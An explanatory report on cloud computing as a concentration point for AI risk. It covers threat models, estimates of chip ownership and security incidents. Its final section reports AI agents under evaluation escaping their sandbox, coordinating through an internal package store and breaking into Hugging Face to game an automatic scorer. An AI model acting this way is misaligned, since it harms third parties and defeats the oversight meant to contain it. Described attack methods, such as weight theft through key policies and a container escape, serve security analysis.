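# Cloud computing as a concentration point for AI risk, and the security of outsourced computation

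## Renting computation and whom the customer has to trust

Cloud computing means renting computing power over a network from a cloud provider, a company with its own data centres. Customers range from small firms with a website to the developers of the most powerful AI models, most of which run on machines that a few companies own. A developer using these machines has to protect above all the model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, because anyone who copies them can run the model. The model's users also have to protect the text, images and records they send to it.

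*The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), the standard definition, from the US standards agency, lists five characteristics, three of which matter for security. Customers can obtain machines automatically, without dealing with a person at the provider. The provider pools its machines among many customers, who generally do not know exactly where their work runs. The provider also meters what each customer uses.

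### What a customer can rent

A customer who wants the most control rents a bare machine, a physical server that it shares with nobody and on which it installs its own operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer. A program called the hypervisor runs on a physical server and divides it into several virtual machines, so unrelated customers may share the server. Both options fit what Mell and Grance call infrastructure as a service, in which the customer controls the operating system, the storage and the programs it installs, but not the underlying infrastructure.

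With managed training, the customer gives up more control. It hands over data, code and settings, and the provider's software picks the machines, starts the job, restarts it after a failure and stores the resulting weights. A customer can also pay for answers from a model that somebody else hosts, without renting a machine. Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI services all offer this.

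*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, lists three parties that usually have a stake in a running model: the owner of the model, the owner of the data that goes into it, and the service provider. If a developer rents machines from a cloud provider and uses them to sell access to its model, the developer runs the service and the cloud provider supplies the equipment. If the cloud provider sells access to the developer's model, the cloud provider also runs the service, and the developer's weights are in a system that the developer does not operate.

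### The layers of a rented AI server

The lowest layer is the building, with its power, cooling, locks and cables. The provider controls the building and therefore decides who can physically access a server. Each server has a main processor, memory and usually several accelerators, the chips that do most of an AI model's arithmetic. All of these contain firmware, small programs that run before any operating system starts. The main processor's manufacturer writes and signs that chip's own firmware, and the provider decides when to install a new version.

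The provider's host operating system and hypervisor run above the firmware. The hypervisor creates virtual machines, can pause or delete them, and on ordinary hardware can read and change their memory. Each virtual machine runs its own operating system, called the guest system, which the customer chooses and keeps up to date.

The accelerator is physically separate from the main processor, so everything confidential has to travel between the two. The provider owns the chip, its maker supplies the firmware, and the guest system runs the driver that sends it work. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker can use the accelerator's debugging features, such as memory dumps and performance counters, to get around protections elsewhere. The serving software, at the top of the stack, loads the weights, takes in prompts and sends back answers. The developer controls this software on rented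 machines, while the provider controls it on its own hosted service.

The control plane sits beside the stack. It is the set of administration interfaces people use to start, copy, reconfigure and shut down everything else. The provider operates it, and the customer's administrators log in to it every day.

Under the *Shared Responsibility Model* of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, AWS operates everything from the host operating system down to the physical security of the building, and a customer renting a virtual machine is responsible for the guest system and everything that runs on it. The customer has no say over what the hypervisor does to the guest system, even though the customer is responsible for that system.

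Even the boundary is less clear than the policy suggests. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI points out in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) that the provider typically supplies both the firmware that starts a virtual machine and the simulated security chip that records what the machine has loaded, and that the user controls neither. ANSSI uses "trusted computing base" to mean all the components in which a flaw could break the security of the whole system. For an ordinary cloud customer, that base includes nearly everything described above.

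### Why the provider can normally read data in use

Security engineers protect three properties. Confidentiality means that nobody unauthorised reads the data. Integrity means that nobody alters the data or the computation, or at least that nobody does so undetected. Availability means that the service keeps running. Encryption mainly protects confidentiality. In its guidance on patient records in the cloud, the US health department (HHS) notes that encrypting a record does not ensure that it is free of corruption by malware or that a doctor can reach it in an emergency. Other cryptographic tools, such as digital signatures, can reveal that a file has changed.

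Engineers also distinguish data at rest (in storage), data in transit (on a network) and data in use (in a computation). Protection for the first two is now common. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group that promotes secure hardware, calls data in use "the new frontier" in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023).

The model's weights are stored encrypted in a storage service. When a server starts, it obtains the key from a key-management service, decrypts the weights in its memory and loads them onto the accelerators. The prompt arrives over an encrypted connection, and software at the receiving end decrypts it. The accelerators then multiply the numbers that represent the prompt by the weights, one layer of the model after another. With ordinary encryption, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives a meaningless result, so the accelerators must use the decrypted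 ones. The server encrypts the answer only when sending it back. Homomorphic encryption would allow the accelerators to compute on the weights and prompt without decrypting them, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged it too immature for AI at the scale and speed required.

Apple's service for private AI requests has the same limit. Apple's 2024 announcement of the service, *Private Cloud Compute*, explains that a large model needs unencrypted access to the request, which rules out the kind of end-to-end encryption that protects Apple's messaging app. For cloud customers in general, ANSSI says the consequence is that the provider can access the memory of their virtual machines "without any restrictions". The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS, notes that unauthorised people may also modify data while it is being processed in clear text.

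Amazon says that the Nitro System, the hardware and software beneath its virtual machines, has no mechanism for anyone to log in to a host or read a customer's memory. Staff who maintain a server can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWSInsider (2024) reported that the company makes the same claim about data that customers send to accelerators.

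The system probably protects customers well against a curious employee. It protects them less against Amazon, which designed it and could design the next version differently. Amazon has written the guarantee into its service terms, and an outside security firm has reviewed the design, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic caution that people outside a provider can find such controls difficult to verify. ANSSI's statement and Amazon's can both be true, because ANSSI is describing what a provider's position allows and Amazon is describing what it has chosen to build.

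### Whom the customer might fear

An honest-but-curious provider runs the computation correctly but reads whatever it can. Data can also be exposed by accident. Apple gives the example of a machine that decrypts incoming traffic and logs thousands of requests while engineers troubleshoot a fault. A malicious provider may also alter the computation or return false results, for example by answering with a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for or by tampering with weights during training. Because it owns the building, it can also probe a server's memory and wiring directly.

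The insider is a single employee or contractor who abuses the access that comes with the job. Providers have strong reasons to guard against such people. AWS says that it logs all administrative operations, traces each one to a real person and monitors for unusual activity in real time. Protection is weaker during an outage, when administrators of cloud AI services can generally use highly privileged access. Apple considers it exceptionally difficult to enforce limits on that access while administrators are using it.

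Outside intruders want the same access and often try to get it by stealing an administrator's credentials. AI makes that access more valuable. According to the Atlantic Council's 2026 policy brief *Securing cloud infrastructure for AI*, model weights, training data and research methods are concentrated in cloud environments that state hackers continue to target. The brief also warns that neoclouds, newer providers that rent out mainly AI chips, may lack the mature security operations of the hyperscalers, the largest data-centre owners.

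A state that can order a cloud provider to disclose data does not need to break in. HHS notes that American health-privacy rules bind a provider to its contract but still allow it to disclose records where the law requires. A provider that can read prompts can hand them over, but one that stores encrypted records without the key can hand over only ciphertext, unless the order also requires it to change its software. ANSSI also considers attackers who can coerce chip makers.

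Pooling also exposes a customer to hostile customers on the same physical machine. A hostile customer may infer secrets from shared parts of the processor, or break out of its own partition and gain an administrator's powers. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Wiz disclosed a flaw that allowed such an escape in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, software that lets containers (partitions lighter than virtual machines) use NVIDIA's chips. The Atlantic Council stresses that such a flaw in a popular component affects customers whichever provider they use.

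When a customer rents servers to attack third parties, run a stolen model or train a dangerous one, the roles reverse, and the provider has to protect others from the customer. Self-service makes this harder because the renter may never speak to anyone, but metering helps the provider monitor, control and report how much each customer uses.

Several of these adversaries differ more in motive than in technical access. An employee who controls the hypervisor, an intruder with that employee's password and a provider under a secret order can all do much the same things to a virtual machine. A provider's internal rules may stop the employee, but they don't stop the provider itself.

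### A developer, a provider and a hospital

Suppose a developer keeps its model's weights on a cluster (a group of linked servers) rented from a cloud provider. A hospital sends patients' notes to the model and receives draft summaries. The developer encrypts everything in storage and in transit but uses no special hardware protection. The table lists what each party could do in this situation, whether or not it would.

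| Party | Could read | Could alter | Could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Its own notes and the summaries | What it sends | Its own use |
| Developer | Weights, notes and summaries | The model, the serving software and the summaries | The whole service |
| Cloud provider, curious or malicious | Weights, notes and summaries while in memory | All of these, if malicious | Everything, by cutting power or network |
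| Insider at the provider | Whatever the job's access reaches; on a locked-down host perhaps nothing | The same | Often individual machines |
| Intruder with the developer's administrator account | Weights, and notes after a change to the service | The model and its settings | The service, by deleting or reconfiguring it |
| State with power over the provider | Whatever the provider can read | Whatever the law lets it order | The service, by order |
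| Fellow customer | Nothing if isolation holds; after an escape, much of what the host can read | The same | The shared machine, after an escape |
| Chip manufacturer, or someone with its secret keys | Potentially anything on the chip, through altered firmware | The same | The machines, through faulty firmware |
| Renter running a stolen copy elsewhere | The stolen weights | That copy, including its safeguards | Nothing at the hospital |

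The attack in the intruder's row involves no code-breaking. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how it would work against a developer on Amazon's cloud. The intruder logs in with the stolen administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage and identifies the key that protects them. The intruder then edits the policy that governs who may use the key, adds their own name, and asks the key-management service to decrypt, which it does as designed.

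The hospital is in the weakest position. It depends on the developer, on a cloud provider it may not have chosen, and on anyone who can get into either one's systems. If the developer promises not to keep the notes, the hospital has no ordinary way to check. American law binds each company in the chain. Under federal guidance quoted by the law firm Mintz (2016), a cloud provider that handles patient records as a subcontractor has its own legal duties. HHS applies these duties even to a provider that holds only encrypted records and no key. The provider also may not block the hospital's access to the records. Cryptography cannot guarantee that access, because it cannot stop the owner of a data center from turning off the power.

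### Two claims in dispute

One claim is that concentration makes the cloud both a source of risk and a place to exercise oversight. If a few companies hold most of the machines, a single break-in, coercive order or outage can affect many developers and hospitals. A government that wants to supervise AI would also have only a few firms to deal with, and those firms can see who rents large clusters and can refuse service. How true each part of this claim is depends on how concentrated ownership is, what has gone wrong at providers, and how much a provider can learn about a customer's work from the outside.

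The other claim is that technique can replace trust in the provider. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says that checking evidence and releasing keys "replace direct platform trust". In that design, the hardware produces a signed statement of what software it is running, and a key service releases the key to the encrypted weights only if the statement matches the model owner's policy. The software then runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor built to prevent the machine's operator from reading or changing its contents. NVIDIA lists threats the design does not cover, including physical attack, a compromised key administrator and an operator who turns the machine off. ANSSI values the technology as an extra layer of defence but rejects the claim that it can replace trust in the provider. It tells customers who consider their provider hostile to switch to one they trust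 or to use dedicated hardware on premises they control.

Apple has put a version of the claim into practice. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes running Apple's private AI service on Google's cloud with NVIDIA chips, while promising users the same privacy as in Apple's own data centres. In addition to using secure hardware, Apple keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the machines and, for the components most useful to a data thief, requires evidence rooted in at least two independent vendors. If the design works, an iPhone owner needs to rely much less on Google's good conduct, but still relies on the chip makers and on Apple, which decides what software the phone will accept.

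## How concentrated AI computation is: estimates of who owns and uses the chips

The claim that the cloud concentrates AI risk starts from how developers train large models. Thousands of chips work on the same model at once, each handling part of the data or part of the model, and they must exchange results at every step before continuing. Slow links leave expensive chips idle, so developers pack the chips into buildings with very fast internal networks and many megawatts of power. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, one of the leading models of 2024, on 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), and built a cluster of 100,000 later that year. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, produced most of the public estimates on this subject.

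Few companies can pay for machines on this scale. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, and its president has testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the whole industry spends close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centres, enough to consume most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers leading the build-out. Developers without such profits rent computing power. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins write in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024) that much of the training of frontier models (the most capable of their time) takes place inside Google, Microsoft and Amazon or through their partnerships with AI developers.

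If that is right, a few owners hold the machines that most powerful models depend on, and a developer has little choice about whom to trust. Researchers can try to count these owners and measure how much of the computation they hold.

### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world total, equivalent to about five million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity they rent abroad.

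These figures are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI converts each chip by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. One of Google's recent TPUs, the AI chips it designs for itself, counts as about 2.3 H100s. A chip's actual performance depends on the task and can differ from its specified peak, so the unit may overstate the capacity of some designs. This matters most for Google, whose capacity is mainly TPUs.

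Companies rarely publish how many chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales, starting with each manufacturer's revenue and average prices. NVIDIA makes most of the world's AI chips, and it has repeatedly told investors that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts have estimated how that half is divided. The research firm Omdia, for example, estimated that Microsoft bought 485,000 of NVIDIA's AI chips in 2024, while Meta bought 224,000 and Oracle 125,000.

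Epoch AI then checks these shares against each company's spending on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share of NVIDIA's sales had stayed at 11% in 2025, NVIDIA's chips would have taken a shrinking part of Meta's budget while AI was driving that budget up. Epoch AI thought this implausible and raised the share to about 13%. It credits Google with all TPUs and Amazon with all Trainium chips, which Amazon designs. Finally, it runs the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reports the median.

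The hyperscalers' combined figure is more certain than the split between them, because NVIDIA's disclosures constrain the total. The 2025 split relies on analysts' figures from 2024 and the very start of 2025, although NVIDIA's shipments of computing capacity almost tripled during 2025. Oracle's share is the least certain, because it rests on a single firm's estimate for 2024 and little earlier data. The total also varies between editions. Epoch AI put the five companies' share of the world's capacity at about two-thirds in its newsletter, up from around 60%. Differences of a few percentage points mean little, but both versions show a modest rise over two years from an already high level.

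Epoch AI counts a chip when its manufacturer books the sale, which can be months before anyone switches it on. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. Epoch AI also defines ownership informally, and lists some data centres as a technology company's even though outside investors own part of them. When a laboratory rents chips, Epoch AI assigns them to the cloud company, which suits questions of security because that company normally controls the machines.

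Much of the 71% is not for rent. Meta owned roughly a tenth of the world's capacity at the end of 2025 and had no cloud business. It uses its chips to choose posts and advertisements for its users and to train its own models. Google says that about half of its AI capacity goes to Google Cloud. Subtracting Meta's tenth and half of Google's quarter from the 71% leaves at most about half of the world's capacity for rent, because Amazon and Microsoft also keep some of theirs for themselves. This smaller figure is more relevant to how much choice developers have among cloud providers, while the 71% is more relevant to the risk of a break-in at one of the five companies.

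### Who uses them

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading laboratories had at the end of 2025 for research, training and answering users' requests. SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of SpaceX.

| Laboratory | Capacity used, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Main owners of the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
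| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | SpaceX |

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, yet together they account for about 48% of the five laboratories' total computation, so nearly half of that total runs on machines owned by others. The share could be as low as 30% or as high as 64% if every error ran in the same direction, but that is unlikely. Whatever the exact share, two of the world's most important developers rent nearly all their hardware, which is the best evidence for the concentration argument.

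The estimates differ a good deal in quality. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts that power into chips using the mix of models NVIDIA was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending gives 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table. Anthropic's figure rests mainly on a memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts. A competitor's guess is weak evidence, and this one seems high given reports that Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI that year. But one Amazon campus in Indiana, widely reported to have been built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100-equivalents, so a total above a million is plausible.

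For Google DeepMind, Epoch AI has to estimate how Google divides its own chips. It starts with about five million H100-equivalents and assumes that 69% were running, which gives 3.4 million. Google has confirmed that it splits its computing evenly between Google Cloud and other uses. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind's models use 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, which comes to 1.58 million. Both the 35% and the 57% involve what Epoch AI calls "significant guesswork". Epoch AI also assumes that Meta's AI laboratory uses about half of Meta's chips, a share it bases partly on off-hand remarks on a podcast and describes as "pretty rough".

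The estimates also depend on which chips are counted. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also run on services that Microsoft, Amazon and Google operate and sell to their own customers. Epoch AI counts the chips that run these services for Anthropic, which pays for them, and tries to exclude them for OpenAI, which historically did not pay for them. This choice could change either company's estimate by 10% to 25%. About a tenth of Anthropic's capacity appears to be used for these services. The security problem is out of proportion to that share, because the cloud provider runs the service as well as the machines.

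### Why revenue and maps give different answers

Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, measures what businesses pay for cloud services, which came to $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026. According to Synergy's figures in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026), Amazon had 26% of the market, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Oracle and the Chinese company Alibaba had 4% each, followed by SpaceX with 3% and CoreWeave with 2%.

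This order differs from that of chip ownership. Google probably owns more AI chips than any other company but comes third by revenue, since it uses half of its chips itself. Meta, another of the largest owners, is absent. Oracle bought enough chips to count as a hyperscaler but has only 4% of the market. A provider could also lead this ranking without leading in AI, because AI services make up only about a third of the spending that Synergy measures. The rest goes to things like databases and ordinary virtual machines.

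Anthropic has 2% of the market, though it owns almost no chips. It rents machines and sells access to the models that run on them, and Synergy counts part of this business as a cloud platform. Amazon can earn revenue by renting out a chip, and Anthropic can then earn revenue from using the same chip. Revenue also depends on prices. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre and part of another, possibly well above the usual rate. A high price increases the owner's market share even if the number of chips stays the same.

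Synergy Research Group's figures are still useful for showing the trend. Its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts Amazon, Microsoft and Google's combined share of the cloud market at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. Their share fell back to 61% in 2026 as customers spread their spending a little more widely.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues at Oxford instead counted cloud regions, which are groups of linked data centres in one area. Customers must choose the region where their work will run. In October 2023, the researchers checked the websites and customer interfaces of six large providers, three American and three Chinese, and found 187 regions in 39 countries. Customers could rent graphics processors, the usual type of AI chip, in 101 of those regions, across 30 countries. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, together almost as many as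 the rest of the world.

Only nine regions offered the H100, then the most powerful chip for training. Eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. American export rules explain why China had none, but not why most other countries also had older chips. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that suppliers serve their home market first, and that early demand and economies of scale then keep capacity there. A later Oxford count, summarised in ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI chips. These 132 were in 33 countries, 24 of which had equipment suitable for training. AI regions were more common than in the earlier count, but most countries still had none.

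The 2023 census counts a region with a few dozen chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. The researchers asked people at the cloud companies for quantities, but nobody would give any. The census also left out TPUs, the private clusters of companies such as Meta, and smaller cloud providers. Region counts can differ greatly from estimates of capacity. China, for example, had over a quarter of the regions with AI chips in 2023, but Chinese companies owned about a twentieth of the world's AI capacity two years later. The figures are from different years, and one measures location while the other measures ownership, but these differences come nowhere near explaining the gap. The census is better evidence of which governments have AI data centres under their jurisdiction than of who controls most of the computation.

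### Evidence against the argument

Epoch AI thinks that the five frontier laboratories together probably used less than half of the world's running AI capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI used perhaps 10% to 15%. Recommendation systems use a large part of the remainder, and smaller developers and models for images, sound, biology and robotics also need chips. Under the September estimates, the five laboratories used 38% of the total if 16 million H100-equivalents were running, and about half if only 12 million were. The second figure is somewhat too high, because Google DeepMind and Meta would also have had fewer chips if fewer were running overall.

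This spare capacity weakens the idea that whoever supplies the frontier laboratories controls AI computation in general, but it may not last. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. Epoch AI gives a simple example in which two laboratories with 20% of the world's capacity grow a third faster than everybody else. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration. It shows how quickly a minority share could become a majority, but it would be a bad forecast, because chip production and investment would probably fail to keep up.

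Neoclouds challenge the hyperscalers more directly. The largest, CoreWeave, grew from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, NVIDIA sold $107.6 billion of data-centre products. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion, 71% more than a year before, as Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports. Sales to everyone else, including AI clouds and industrial companies, nearly tripled to $47.5 billion. Those growth rates imply that the hyperscalers' share of NVIDIA's data-centre sales fell from about 69% to 56% in a year.

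I would expect the ownership share to follow only slowly, if at all.

 

The figures cover one quarter's purchases and leave out the chips that Google and Amazon make for themselves, whereas the 71% covers everything the companies have accumulated. NVIDIA may also have changed its definition of a hyperscaler. It told investors that hyperscalers made up only slightly more than half of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, which is hard to reconcile with 69% three months earlier.

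Neoclouds also depend on the companies they are supposed to displace. Two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, provided 45% and 20% of CoreWeave's revenue in early 2026. Microsoft resells some capacity that it rents from neoclouds, so a business that contracts with Microsoft may have its data on a neocloud's machines and have to trust both companies.

Some laboratories are trying to own more of the hardware they use. xAI built its own data centres in Memphis, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026 instead of only renting them. By the third quarter, Google's cloud revenue included substantial sales of TPU systems to other data-centre operators. A developer that owned its hardware would no longer have to trust the company it had rented from, but it would still have to trust the chip maker. SpaceX, meanwhile, has started renting capacity to Anthropic and Google.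 This makes Anthropic less dependent on any one supplier, but it also means that Anthropic runs its work on machines owned by a direct competitor, as it already did at Google.

Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, make AI users less dependent on renting from a particular company. Anyone with enough chips can run one, and some businesses buy their own machines for control or privacy. The hospital in the earlier example could keep its patients' notes in its own building. Many users will still choose the cloud, because the hyperscalers host open-weight models too. Publishing the weights also doesn't spread training across more organisations. Meta trained Llama 3 405B, an open-weight model, on a cluster that very few organisations could have afforded.

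Distributed training would go further by removing the need for a single large site. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then shares only the accumulated changes, which greatly reduces the traffic between sites compared with exchanging results at every step. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights), on machines spread over three continents. This showed that the method works over ordinary long-distance connections, though at a size well below the frontier of its day. Llama 3 405B, from the same year, has about forty times as many parameters.

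Whether distributing a run across sites reduces concentration depends on who owns the sites. A provider that links several of its own campuses gets around the limits on electrical power in any one place, but its customer still relies on the same company. If many independent owners take part, no single owner can end the run by switching off its machines. However, somebody could read the weights at any site that holds a full copy of the model, and any participant could send back false results. The developer would also know much less about many small providers than about one large one, which it can at least bind by contract.

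## What has gone wrong at cloud providers: the incident record

Ownership figures show how many developers depend on the same few companies. The main evidence of how those companies fail is a small number of incidents that providers, customers or outside investigators have described in detail. In the best-documented intrusion into a large provider, which was unrelated to AI, the intruders abused a kind of login system that cloud providers also use to control access to rented servers.

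### A stolen signing key at Microsoft

When a user logs in to a cloud service, the provider issues a temporary digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The rest of the service accepts any token with a valid signature, so anyone with the key can make tokens in other people's names without knowing their passwords.

In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group associated with China, used a stolen Microsoft key in this way to read email. The intrusion affected the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, according to Industrial Cyber's *CSRB reports Microsoft Exchange breach by Storm-0558, urges security reforms*. Microsoft had earlier put the number of organisations at 25, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*.

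The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of US officials and private experts that investigated serious security incidents, found that Microsoft had created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts. The key should not have worked for business or government accounts, but a second flaw in Microsoft's login system allowed it to. Together, the key and the flaw could have opened essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

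Microsoft learned of the theft from the US State Department, whose security staff noticed unusual activity in their mail logs on 15 June. They could see it because the department paid for more detailed logs than Microsoft included in its cheaper licences. In September 2023 Microsoft suggested that the key had leaked in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It later admitted to the Cyber Safety Review Board that this account was inaccurate, but did not correct it publicly until March 2024. When the Board reported, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

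The US Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the 2023 Microsoft Exchange hack "was preventable and should never have occurred" (quoted in Schneier, 2024). It blamed a series of avoidable errors and an inadequate security culture at Microsoft, which it considered especially serious because so many customers rely on the company.

For a developer that rents machines, the method matters more than the emails, because a forged administrator's token would give an intruder the same route to stored weights as the stolen administrator account in the hospital example. However, the Board's finding concerned email and does not establish that this key would have opened a customer's servers. Centralisation also helped once Microsoft knew of the theft, because the company could protect every customer by rejecting tokens signed with the stolen key, without asking them to install anything.

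### Failed separation between customers

Storm-0558 attacked from outside, but an attacker can also rent space on a machine and try to reach the other customers on it. The 2025 flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit made this possible on some shared AI servers. Containers on a server share its operating system, so the toolkit has to connect each one to the AI chips from the host, and part of the toolkit runs with administrator privileges on the whole machine.

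Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes how its researchers exploited this. The privileged part of the toolkit inherited settings from the container it was preparing. One standard Linux setting makes a program load an extra code file when it starts. An attacker could point that setting to a malicious file inside the container, and the toolkit would run the file with full control of the host. The attack needed only the malicious file and three lines of configuration.

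An attacker with that control could read or alter the data and models of every other customer on the machine. In its advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), NVIDIA listed data tampering, denial of service and information disclosure among the possible effects. The flaw received a severity score of 9.0 out of 10.

Wiz reported the flaw at a hacking contest on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. According to the flaw's official public record, the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation as of 18 July. This is weak evidence about what happened later, because the bulletin was only three days old. Unlike Microsoft, NVIDIA could not fix the problem everywhere at once, because each company running the toolkit had to install the new version or switch off the faulty part.

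The number of cloud customers the flaw exposed depends on how providers separated them. If a provider gives each customer a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container is still inside their own virtual machine. Wiz recommends at least one such barrier and warns against relying on containers alone. It calls the flaw a "systemic risk" because all the major cloud providers use the toolkit, but it does not count the services that run different customers' containers side by side. Wiz sells cloud security and belongs to Google, a cloud provider. NVIDIA confirmed the flaw, so the mechanism is well established, but the size of the risk is much less certain.

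Wiz had already tested several services that run customers' AI models. In 2024 it uploaded a specially made model to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share and run models. Some model files can contain program code as well as weights, and Wiz used such a file to get into Hugging Face's infrastructure. TechTarget reported that the researchers could then reach other customers' data and models.

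At Replicate, another hosting service, the researchers found a flaw that would have exposed other customers' prompts, according to Wiz's *The risk in malicious AI models*. They then tested SAP AI Core, a service for businesses. Starting with an ordinary customer's access, they bypassed a control on network traffic and reached SAP's internal network. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes how an attacker could have used the flaws to take over the service and reach customers' private AI files and their accounts on other clouds. SAP had fixed the flaws by the time Wiz published them, according to SC Media's *SAP AI Core flaws show risks of training AI in shared environments*.

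Wiz argues that AI hosting is especially prone to such failures because running a customer's model amounts to running whatever code the customer chooses. This is a good reason to expect the problem elsewhere, but three successful tests do not establish a failure rate, because Wiz chose which services to test and a security company has little reason to publicise a test that finds nothing. The tests also show what an attacker could have reached, which may be more than any attacker has reached.

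### The attack on Hugging Face

Two years later, Hugging Face suffered a real intrusion by AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes, environments meant to isolate them from the internet, and switched off the safeguards that normally stop its models from hacking. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and others on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

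The agents could get software packages through Artifactory, a package store OpenAI ran internally. OpenAI explains in its technical report that the agents exploited a previously unknown flaw in the store to reach the internet. They also used the store to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The three investigators work at METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI systems.

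Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their tasks. After studying the agents' recorded reasoning, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the agents were looking for a way to make the tasks appear solved.

#### From a dataset to the internal network

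The agents started with login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a dataset that pointed to files on Hugging Face's own server. When the platform processed the dataset, it returned those files, which included credentials for its internal systems. Another agent then exploited a flaw in how the platform handled a dataset's settings to run commands on the server. According to OpenAI, the agents eventually ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets.

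They then moved through the network mostly by using existing credentials and permissions. A misconfigured shared account had administrator rights over several internal clusters, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary of Hugging Face's investigation by the IT company noze. The agents also found a signing key and used it to make their own tokens, as Storm-0558 had done at Microsoft. They used another stolen key to join the company's private network of 181 devices. They got from a single server to administrator access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

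#### What the agents reached

OpenAI reports that the agents obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also modified a private repository and opened a draft request to add the change to the main code, which caused Hugging Face's automated systems to run code for them. Nobody merged or released the change. Hugging Face's earlier investigation had found no unauthorised changes to its code, according to noze. The agents' copy of the code had been deleted along with the request, which may explain why the two accounts differ.

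*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of the damage. According to that summary, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. The agents also read records of searches on the dataset server. OpenAI adds that agents used a forged token to download a 731-megabyte private CyberGym file from a user's account, and copied some private data into public datasets. It also says an agent read ten protected rows of a dataset for evaluating models, but does not say whether that dataset was one of the five.

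Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or apps. It also checked its published software packages, and noze reports that they matched their expected digests, which are short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the file. This is good evidence that the agents did not alter the packages.

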